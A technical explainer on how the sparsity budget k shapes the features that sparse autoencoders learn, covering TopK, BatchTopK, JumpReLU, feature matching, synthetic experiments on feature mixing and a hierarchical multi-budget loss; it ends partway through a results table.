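# How sparsity budgets change the features learned by sparse autoencoders

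## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its sparsity budget controls

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input using a small number of active hidden units. Researchers use SAEs mostly to study other neural networks. They take a vector of activations from a layer of a language model, and the SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The input can also be raw data, such as image patches. The sparsity budget, k, is the number of hidden units the SAE can activate for each input, either exactly or on average.

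Training an SAE again with a different sparsity budget, k, gives a different set of directions, so the choice of k partly determines which features a researcher can find. Even so, k is often described in the literature as a setting for how much detail to keep.

A *latent* is a hidden unit of an SAE. Its *decoder direction* is the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active, and the *dictionary* is the set of all decoder directions. A *learned feature* is a latent together with its decoder direction.

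### Why researchers look for sparse directions

Single neurons in a network are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced this effect in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were often active, but it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity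 in its neighbours, and this interference stays low only while few features are active at once.

On this view, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list, and the task is to find that list. Olshausen and Field worked on this problem in the 1990s as the sparse coding of natural images. Sparse coding is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every input. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) replaced that step with a single pass through an encoder that keeps only the k largest hidden units. Makhzani and Frey also found that k affects the features learned. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, k = 100 gave very local features, and lowering k to 40 gave features with longer pen strokes. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same idea to large language models,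 training a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an input vector with d entries, and let the SAE have m latents, with m usually much larger than d. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, lightly adapted, the SAE computes

$$s = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(s), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

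The encoder matrix produces a score s for every latent. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the activation values z. The decoder multiplies each activation value by that latent's decoder direction (a column of the decoder matrix), adds the results, and adds a constant vector. Training adjusts all the matrices and constants to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z),$$

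where the first term is the reconstruction error and S(z) is a penalty for using too many latents. Some methods leave the penalty out. Many add a further term that revives dead latents, the ones that have stopped activating on anything; Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures.

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in z, averaged over inputs. It has to be kept low because an SAE can otherwise reconstruct its input perfectly without learning new features. With twice as many latents as dimensions, it can give each axis one latent for positive values and one for negative values, which makes the dictionary just a list of the neurons.

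### Four ways to set the sparsity

The early SAEs for language models use a ReLU for σ, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and an L1 penalty, where S(z) is the sum of the activation values. A larger λ drives more of these values to zero, but the penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. If a latent has a decoder direction of length one and its correct value on some input is a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so with a = 3 and λ = 1 the latent's value is 2.5. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) criticize L1 for this shrinkage. They also point out that an SAE can lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all its activation values and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate. People who train with L1 usually fix the decoder directions at length one to prevent this.

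TopK removes the penalty. For each input, it keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error (plus the term for dead latents). Suppose an SAE has five latents, A to E, and an input gives them the scores in the second column below. The columns after it show the activation values after selection and a final ReLU.

| Latent | Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
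|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| B | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (selected, then zeroed) |
| E | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents | | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At k = 4 the selection includes latent D, but its score is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and only three latents are active. If this happens on enough inputs, L0 falls below k. With the ReLU, k is therefore only an upper limit on L0, and L0 has to be measured. Gao and colleagues include this ReLU in their code and report that the training curves look the same without it, since the selected scores are almost always positive at any reasonable k. The k in this example is unreasonably high, at four of five latents. Makhzani and Frey's version has no ReLU, so latent D would stay active at −0.2 and subtract a little of its decoder direction.

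A fixed k suits text poorly because some words carry far more information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore pool the scores of a batch of n inputs and keep the n × k highest. Suppose k is 2 and the batch contains the input in the table and a second input with scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.9. The method keeps the four highest of the ten scores, which are 3.1, 1.8 and 0.6 from the first input and 0.5 from the second. The average is two active latents per input, but the first input has three and the second has one. In an SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained this way, the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. The cluster of inputs at the low end came from the marker that opens every text, where there is hardly anything to describe.

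With BatchTopK, the latents active on one input depend on the other inputs in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence by replacing the selection with one fixed threshold for all latents. They set the threshold to the average, over many batches, of the smallest selected score. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses nearly the same method but applies the ReLU before the selection, which doesn't change the result. The fixed threshold doesn't force the average L0 to equal k, so the average can be higher or lower than k on text unlike the training text.

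JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which is learned during training. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. With thresholds of 1.0 for latent A, 2.0 for B and 0.5 for C, the input in the table activates A and C but not B, even though B scores higher than C. TopK can't produce this result because it always keeps the highest scores. The penalty S(z) is the number of active latents, so shrinking the value of a latent that stays active doesn't reduce it. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one almost never changes the count on a given input, so ordinary gradients are zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use the average loss over many inputs, which changes smoothly, and estimate its slope from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises a threshold when removing those borderline activations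 would add less to the reconstruction error than the λ that each of them adds to the penalty.

Researchers set k directly in TopK and BatchTopK, but with L1 or JumpReLU they set λ and learn the resulting L0 only after training. To compare methods at 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues needed JumpReLU penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B, so a coefficient tuned on one model is a poor guide to the coefficient another model needs. All four methods, as described, are for dense autoencoders, in which a latent has one activation value for the whole input. Convolutional autoencoders also need a budget for positions, because a feature can appear at many of them.

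### Budget, dictionary size and the usual plot

Dictionary size is the total number of directions, and the sparsity budget is how many of them can be used for one input. Experimenters can vary the two independently. Bussmann and colleagues held the budget, k, at 32 while increasing the dictionary from 3,072 latents to 24,576. They also held the dictionary at 12,288 latents while increasing k from 16 to 64.

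More of either lowers the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted an equation to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs:

$$L(m,k) = e^{\,-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln m \,-\, 0.042\ln k \ln m} \;+\; e^{\,-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}.$$

L is the error as a share of what one would get by always guessing the average activation. Working the equation out for two dictionary sizes gives these values:

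| Dictionary size (m) | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The second term of the equation does not depend on m, the number of latents. At k = 32 it is about 0.20, so if the fit held at every width, adding latents could never bring the reconstruction error below that value. The fit cannot hold exactly at every width because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary that explains nothing could still reconstruct everything perfectly at k = 1 by having a direction for every possible activation.

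Each row of the table corresponds to a curve in the plot that appears in most papers on SAE methods. L0 is on the horizontal axis and reconstruction error is on the vertical axis. Each point is a trained SAE, and the curve falls from left to right. Researchers draw one curve per method, normally at a common dictionary size, and judge the method with the lowest curve to be the best. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this plot to compare JumpReLU with TopK and an older method on Gemma 2 9B.

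The comparison assumes that every point on a curve is an equally legitimate SAE, so long as its L0 is low enough to count as sparse, and that choosing between them is a matter of taste or convenience. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state this assumption explicitly and reject it, and some SAEs in their synthetic experiments have the wrong L0.

Experiments on real language models also give reasons to be wary of the plot. When Gao and colleagues raised L0, two reasonable measures of quality moved in opposite directions. Simple patterns of words became worse at explaining when a latent would activate, but up to a point it became easier to find a latent that tracked a known property such as sentiment. Better reconstruction also does not always preserve the model's behaviour better. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at all three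 budgets, but when they fed the reconstructions back into the model, BatchTopK did less damage to its predictions only at k = 16. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that reconstruction alone cannot rank these methods. That seems right, and the same is true of ranking budgets.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

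To find out whether a different k gives different features, one needs a way to decide when two learned features are the same. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 17 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another, or to nothing. The standard tool is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions u and v,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

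The simplest rule pairs each feature in dictionary A with the most similar feature in dictionary B and accepts the match if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.7. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

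A stricter rule allows each latent only one partner. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. It counts a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

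The two rules can disagree. Suppose the decoder directions of two small dictionaries have these cosines:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| a2 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| a3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Under the best-match rule, a1 and a2 both match b1 and a3 matches b3, all with cosines above 0.7, so the dictionaries share three features out of three. A one-to-one assignment can use b1 only once. The highest total cosine comes from pairing a1 with b1, a2 with b2 and a3 with b3 (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.90 = 2.25, against 2.05 if a1 is paired with b2 and a2 with b1). This leaves a2 with a cosine of 0.40, so only two features count as shared. The best-match count also depends on the direction of matching. From B to A, b2 has no match above 0.7, and the count drops to two.

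In practice the gap seems to be small, at least for SAEs of equal size that differ only in their random start. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules and got nearly the same sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of common features hardly changed. There is less reason to expect this when k differs. If one feature at a small budget represents what two features represent at a larger one, several features can have the same nearest neighbour, as a1 and a2 do.

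Both rules use only the latents' directions, not when the latents are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the similarity of two latents' directions does not constrain how much their activity overlaps, or vice versa. Two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active on the same input, for instance because one SAE has split a feature into two latents that cover different contexts. Two latents can also be active on exactly the same inputs, in the same proportions, and have decoder directions at right angles. A high cosine therefore means that two SAEs have found the same direction, but it takes a separate check to tell whether they use it on the same inputs.

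### Stability across budgets, seeds and rewordings

Researchers call a feature "stable" in three senses. A feature is stable across budgets if an SAE trained with a different k learns a similar feature. It is stable across seeds if a similar feature appears when someone retrains the SAE at the same k from a different random start, which is set by a number called the seed. Checking either kind of stability means matching features between two dictionaries, so the result depends on the matching rule. A feature is stable across rewordings if the same latent stays active when the researcher paraphrases an input, which requires no matching because it involves only one SAE.

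A feature can have one kind of stability without the others. It might appear with every random seed at k = 32 but be missing at k = 128. A latent that exists in only one training run might still be active on every paraphrase of a sentence. The kinds are also easy to confuse in experiments. If the SAEs at k = 32 and k = 128 started from different seeds, some of their features would differ even if k were the same. Finding out how many requires training a second SAE at k = 32 with another seed and matching its features against those of the first.

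## Synthetic data with known features: budgets that are too small or too large

By matching two dictionaries, researchers can see that a new budget gave different features, but not which features are better. Judging that requires knowing the right features, and nobody knows them for a real model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives this as the reason for checking quality measures on synthetic data, where the experimenter picks the feature directions, decides how often each one is active, and adds up the active ones to make the inputs. These directions are the *true features*, and the average number active in an input is the *true L0*.

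Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on data of this kind with budgets below, at and above the true L0. In their main experiments, the true features are at right angles to each other, and each active feature's magnitude varies randomly around an average. The SAE has as many latents as there are true features, so a perfect dictionary is possible, with one latent per feature. Most of the SAEs use BatchTopK.

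### A budget of 1.8 when the true L0 is 2

The smallest model has five features, f0 to f4, in a space of 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature f0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

At k = 2 the SAE learned all five features exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained one at k = 1.8, which is possible because the BatchTopK budget is an average. They started this SAE from the correct dictionary, so any errors had to come from training. The latents for f1 to f4 moved away from their features. Each gained a positive component of f0 and no component of the other three. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, the same latents gained a negative component of f0.

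This is *mixing*, which some papers call hedging. A latent that should represent one feature also adds or subtracts part of another. Negative mixing could be very common in language, since most topics are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry whose decoder direction contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

Further runs varied one setting at a time. With k fixed at 1.8, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation, grew with its size, and was zero when the correlation was zero. With the correlation fixed at 0.4 or −0.4, mixing grew as k fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features. Adding small overlaps between the true features, such as superposition would cause, made the results noisier but didn't change the pattern. That test used a k of 1.9 because 1.8 now distorted the latents too much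 to analyse.

### Fifty features, and budgets of 5, 11 and 18

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. Each feature is rarer than the one before it, and the true L0 is 11. The SAE trained at k = 11 recovered the true features. At k = 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. At k = 18, some latents also mixed features together, but many were still correct.

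SAEs fail for different reasons when k is too small and when it is too large. When k is too small, the SAE has to leave out active features on many inputs. A selected latent can then lower the error by including part of an omitted feature. This is true of nearly every pair of features, so nearly every latent shifts away from its true feature. When k is too large, the correct dictionary already reconstructs the data, so mixing features does not lower the error. But other dictionaries reconstruct the data just as well, because the spare latents can make up for errors in the rest. In the extreme case, where every latent can be active on every input, any set of directions that spans the features can reconstruct the data, so the error is no lower for the true ones. Training finds one of these many solutions, and some of its latents may happen to match true features.

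The number of latents that stay intact when the budget is too large seems to vary a lot. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier forum post on the same problem, describes a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. A budget of 6 damaged some latents slightly, and a budget of 8, or 1.6 times the true L0, broke most latents. In the 50-feature model, a budget of 18 was also about 1.6 times the true L0, but many latents stayed intact, so the ratio alone doesn't determine the damage.

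The post also reports a run in which k fell slowly from 10 to 2. While k was above 5, the latents for rare features were the worst. At k = 5 all the latents were correct, and below that the latents for frequent features began to get worse. In a separate run at k = 4, f0, which was correlated with all the other features, had no latent of its own because the SAE had spread it over the other latents.

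### Why mixing lowers the error

Two features are enough to show the cause. The calculation below is not from any of the papers, but its setting is close to that of a proof by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

Let f0 and f1 be directions of length one at right angles, each with magnitude 1 when active. Feature f1 appears alone with probability b, and both appear together with probability c. The SAE has two latents, a budget of k = 1 and no constant terms. Its encoder is *tied*, meaning that a latent's score is the dot product of the input with that latent's own decoder direction. Latent 0 points along f0. Latent 1 starts at f1 and tilts towards f0 by an angle t, so its direction is

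$$w_1 = \cos t\; f_1 + \sin t\; f_0 .$$

If only f1 is active, latent 1 has a score of cos t, and the squared error of the reconstruction is sin² t. If both features are active, latent 1 has a score of cos t + sin t. For a small positive t this is more than latent 0's score of 1, so the SAE selects latent 1, and the squared error is 2 − (cos t + sin t)², which equals 1 − sin 2t. If only f0 is active, latent 0 reconstructs it perfectly. The expected error is therefore

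$$E(t) = b\,\sin^2 t + c\,(1 - \sin 2t).$$

For small t the first term grows like bt², while the second falls by about 2ct. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the error, so long as the two features sometimes appear together. The error is least where tan 2t = 2c/b. With b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the values are:

| Tilt of latent 1 | Error from f1 alone | Error from both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
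| 0° (correct) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5° | 0.002 | 0.083 | 0.085 |
| 10° | 0.009 | 0.066 | 0.075 |
| 17° (minimum) | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.070 |
| 30° | 0.075 | 0.013 | 0.088 |
| 45° | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |

At the minimum, latent 1 is slightly wrong on the inputs where f1 is alone, but it recovers much of f0 on the inputs where the budget is too small to include latent 0. The total error is 30% lower than with the correct dictionary.

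The gain disappears if the SAE can use both latents. If a is the probability that f0 appears alone, the expected error at k = 2 is (a + b + 2c) sin² t, which is lowest at t = 0, where the dictionary is correct. The data and loss are unchanged, so this difference comes from the budget alone.

### What the theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems of this kind. The first, Theorem F.1, concerns two features at right angles, a tied SAE with two latents and no constant terms, and a budget of one latent per input. If the features ever appear together, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them. In a numerical example, the first feature appears alone on 40% of inputs and with the second on another 40%. The correct dictionary has an expected error of 0.4, while one whose first latent mixes the features 60:40 has an expected error of about 0.154.

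Theorem F.2 extends the result to any number of features and any budget K, again for a tied SAE without constant terms. It requires that on some inputs latent i is selected while feature j is active but latent j is not selected. The correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum, because tilting latent i slightly towards feature j lowers the error. The slope at the start of the tilt is

$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid A\,],$$

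where A is the set of such inputs and m_i and m_j are the magnitudes of the two features. In the two-feature calculation this is −2c. An SAE that starts from the correct dictionary will therefore move away from it during training, as the one with k = 1.8 did.

The theorem is about TopK, while most of the experiments use BatchTopK. The theorem applies whenever some input has more than K active features, which can happen even if K equals the true L0. In the five-feature model, an average of 2 features are active per input, but if the features were independent, about 32% of inputs would have three or more. By the theorem, a TopK SAE with K = 2 would mix features on such data too. BatchTopK can use three or four latents on those inputs and fewer on others, which is probably why it found the exact features at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to carry over to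 TopK. The damage from a low budget should carry over, but the exact recovery at the true L0 may not.

The sign of the mixing in the theorem also doesn't match the experiments well. Both magnitudes in the formula are positive, so the slope always favours positive mixing, even for features that are uncorrelated or rarely appear together. The trained SAEs had no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. In a remark after the proof, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state that the direction reverses for negatively correlated features, but their formula doesn't give that result.

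A likely explanation is the decoder bias, a constant vector that the trained SAEs add to every reconstruction and that the theorems leave out. The bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature. A latent then only has to add the difference between the missing feature's average on inputs where the latent is active and its overall average. That difference is positive for positively correlated features, zero for uncorrelated ones and negative for negatively correlated ones, which matches the pattern in the experiments.

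### The correct dictionary loses on reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the size of this effect in the 50-feature model. They built a correct SAE by hand from the true features, limited it to five active latents, and compared it with the SAE they had trained at k = 5. On 100,000 inputs, the mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE, with its mixed latents, and 4.88 for the correct one. In the 20-feature model of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, the errors at k = 4 were 0.42 for the mixed SAE and 0.53 for the correct one.

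They repeated the comparison over a range of budgets, and the trained SAE had the lower error whenever the budget was below 11. This undermines the usual plot of reconstruction error against L0. If a training method always found the true features, its curve would lie above that of an ordinary method that mixes features at any budget below the true L0, and a researcher who trusted the plot would reject the better method. The plot could still be a fair guide at or above the true L0, but nobody knows the true L0 of real activations.

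### Changing the budget during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether raising the budget later in training could repair the harm done by a budget that is too small. In the 50-feature model, they changed k steadily over the first 25,000 training steps until it reached 11, then kept it there for the last 5,000.

The SAE ended with the correct features when k was lowered from 20 to 11, but many latents were still wrong at the end when k was raised from 2 to 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the mixed latents are a local minimum, which the low budget pushed the SAE into so firmly that the correct budget isn't enough to push it out. A budget that is too large doesn't push the SAE toward mixed latents, so there is less to undo. The run that started low had only 5,000 steps at the right budget and might still recover with more training, but the run that started high ended with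 the correct features after no more steps at that budget.

It is therefore safer to search for a good budget by starting high and coming down. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this principle in an automatic search that changes k during training. The search worked well on synthetic data, but it needed so much tuning on language models that they consider its use limited.

The JumpReLU runs were more encouraging. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients λ, although one would expect it to fall steadily as λ increases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the version of JumpReLU they used, a training method from Anthropic. Its penalty is a smooth function of the activation values instead of a count of active latents, and training can adjust the thresholds together with the rest of the SAE. BatchTopK keeps the budget it is given even when that budget is wrong, whereas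 this version of JumpReLU can reach approximately the right L0 by itself, at least when the data have a definite true L0.

### A measure of mixing that needs no known features

On synthetic data one can see mixing by comparing each latent with the true features. For a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose comparing the latents with each other. If several latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions are no longer at right angles. For m latents with decoder directions w₁ to wₘ, the measure is the average size of the cosine similarity over all pairs:

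$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(w_i, w_j) \rvert .$$

The absolute value prevents positive and negative similarities from cancelling out.

Consider the response of c_dec in an example with five latents whose true features are at right angles. In the correct dictionary, every cosine is zero, so c_dec is 0. Suppose the latent for f0 stays unchanged and the other four tilt towards f0 by the 17 degrees of the earlier calculation. The six pairs among the tilted latents then each have a cosine of sin² t, or about 0.084, and the four pairs that include the latent for f0 each have a cosine of sin t, or about 0.29. The average over all ten pairs raises c_dec to about 0.17.

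Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that c_dec rises above zero when two or more latents share a component of an extra feature, provided all the features are at right angles to each other. They found by experiment, not by proof, that c_dec is lowest at the true L0. Across five seeds of the 50-feature model, the minimum was at a budget of 11. The JumpReLU SAEs gave broadly the same curve. When the 50 features shared only 40 dimensions and so overlapped, the minimum was still roughly at the true L0.

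A dictionary can have a low c_dec and still be wrong. Any set of directions at right angles to each other has a c_dec of 0, including the directions of the individual neurons. The measure is useful for comparing SAEs that differ only in their budget, and even then it depends on the true features being nearly at right angles to each other. In real language models, c_dec can stay almost constant over a wide range of budgets.

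### Mixing from too small a dictionary

A shortage of latents in the dictionary has much the same effect as a shortage of active ones. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied this before the work on budgets. Their simplest case has two features at right angles and an SAE with a single latent. Ideally the latent would represent the more frequent feature and ignore the other. They varied how the second feature depends on the first:

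| How the two features occur | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|
| Independently | The first feature only |
| The second only ever with the first | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | The first plus some of the second, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | The first minus some of the second |

The case with independent features supports the earlier explanation of the sign. In that case, the decoder bias contained the second feature with a magnitude of 0.2, exactly the probability that this feature was active, and the latent contained none of it.

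In the second row of the table, the first feature was active on 25% of inputs, and the second was also active on a fifth of those. The second feature's component in the latent was about a quarter as large as the first's. The formula from the two-feature calculation applies here because a single latent has to reconstruct both the inputs with the first feature alone and the inputs with both features. With b = 0.20 and c = 0.05, it gives a tilt of about 13 degrees and a ratio of 0.24 between the second component and the first. Chanin and colleagues also plotted the loss for b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and found its minimum at a mixture of the two features. An L1 penalty of 0.1 did not move the minimum.

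A high enough sparsity penalty prevents mixing, but only when the features are positively correlated. In that case, mixing in some of the second feature makes the latent activate on inputs that contain only the second feature, which raises L0, and the penalty discourages these extra activations. In the other two cases, mixing adds no activations, so the penalty does not discourage it. Giving the SAE a second latent solved the problem for both positively and negatively correlated features, even with a low penalty.

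Adding latents tends to cause a different problem, *absorption*, when one feature only ever occurs with another. The latent for the general feature stops being active whenever a more specific latent is. For instance, a latent for American cities might not activate on Detroit because Detroit has its own latent. A larger dictionary reduces mixing but makes absorption worse.

To look for mixing in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If an old latent's decoder direction included part of a feature that now has its own latent, further training should remove that part. They measured how much of the change in the old latents lay along the new ones and subtracted the amount expected for 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, this "hedging degree" was much higher for narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096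 latents or fewer, and still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest SAE they tried.

In one example, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to respond to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

In the same measurements, L0 affected hedging much less than width did. BatchTopK SAEs had a somewhat higher hedging degree when L0 was very low, but the effect was minor between about 5 and 200. The method isn't well suited to detecting the importance of the budget, because it measures what old latents lose when the dictionary grows, and adding 64 latents does nothing to relieve a shortage of k.

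Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested both shortages together by training SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model. At best, such an SAE learns the 25 most frequent features, of which 7.6 are active on average. Mixing was mildest and c_dec was lowest near k = 7.6. Some mixing remained even at that budget because the dictionary was too small. A smaller dictionary therefore needs a lower k.

### What the synthetic data take for granted

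In the toy models, every feature is a straight direction, each input is a plain sum of features, and in most runs all the features are at right angles. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some features of language models don't fit these assumptions, since some concepts seem to be arranged in circles, but they reply that SAEs fail even without such complications. This reply works well as an argument that a low budget can do harm, but less well as an argument that some budget would do none.

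Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, drop several of the simplifications. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the features overlap, and many can be active only when a more general feature is active. The true L0 is 34. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, reasoning that real models always have more features than the SAE has latents, and varied L0 from 15 to 45. No SAE recovered the features perfectly at any of these budgets.

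They scored each latent as a detector of the true feature it matched best. As L0 rose, latents detected their feature more often when it was active (higher recall), but a smaller share of their activations were correct (lower precision). The best SAE reached an F1 of 0.88, where F1 combines precision and recall and a perfect detector scores 1. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect the features more accurately. When correlations between features were stronger, reconstruction generally improved while F1 fell slightly, as expected if SAEs exploit the correlations by mixing features. Since these SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, some mixing is likely at every budget. The small models succeeded sharply at exactly the true L0, but this may depend on having a latent for every feature.

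The idea of a "correct" budget depends most on the assumption that the true L0 is well defined. In the small models, each feature is either present or absent, so the true L0 can be counted. Real activations may contain many features at very low strength, with no clear line between weak and absent. The benchmark gives some idea of the effect. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the magnitudes vary much more, the latents' directions matched the true features better, but F1 fell for every type of SAE because weak activations were hard to distinguish from interference between overlapping features.

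## Training one dictionary for many budgets

A larger budget tends to make latents harder to describe, as Gao and colleagues found when they explained latents with simple word patterns. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception, a single SAE trained for all budgets from 1 to 128. Its latents were about as easy to describe with 128 active as with 32.

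### A loss that covers every budget

Their method, HierarchicalTopK, changes only the loss. For each input, let x̂ⱼ be the reconstruction from the j latents with the highest activation values. Ordinary TopK training reduces the error at one value of j, the budget k. HierarchicalTopK reduces the average error over a set J of budgets, normally every whole number from 1 to a maximum K:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{x}_j = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \in \text{top}_j} z_i\, w_i .$$

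The extra computation is small because adding the next strongest latent's contribution to x̂ⱼ gives the reconstruction for j + 1. Using only every eighth budget gave the same reconstruction quality.

The following example, which is not from the paper, shows the effect on the strongest latents. An input has magnitudes of 5, 3, 2 and 2 along four features at right angles, and two dictionaries have four latents each. In dictionary A, each latent points along one feature, so the activation values are also 5, 3, 2 and 2. In dictionary B, the first latent points equally along all four features and the other three represent differences between them, such as the first two features minus the last two. The activation values in B are 6, 2, 1 and 1. The squared errors are:

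| Latents kept (j) | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7.25 | 2.25 |

Ordinary training at k = 4 does not favour A or B, since both reconstruct the input perfectly. The hierarchical loss is much lower for B, because its strongest latent alone gives a fair approximation, with a value of 3 along every feature. If the input contains only the first feature, the loss is lower for A, which needs one latent while B needs all four. The hierarchical loss therefore favours latents that approximate common inputs well on their own. These latents match the true features if the features usually appear separately, but may mix features that often appear together.

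### The detection score and the comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky and colleagues used a *detection score* to measure how easy the latents are to describe. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent. The score is high when the predictions match the latent's real activity. If the description is "dates" but the latent is also active on prices, the judge misses the prices and the score falls.

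The score depends only on when a latent is active, so a latent that is active on exactly the right inputs gets a perfect score even if its decoder direction mixes in part of a second feature.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Balagansky and colleagues trained separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at k = 32, 64 and 128, and one hierarchical SAE with K = 128. All had 65,536 latents. For both TopK and BatchTopK, the SAE trained at 128 tended to have lower detection scores than the one trained at 32. The hierarchical SAE had almost the same scores at both budgets. The paper presents the scores as histograms without averages, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

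The hierarchical SAE's reconstructions were about as good as those of the separate SAEs at all three budgets, and much better than those of an ordinary SAE cut down to one or two latents:

| Active latents | Ordinary SAE | Variance it explained | Variance the hierarchical SAE explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TopK, trained at 128 | 0.350 | 0.457 |
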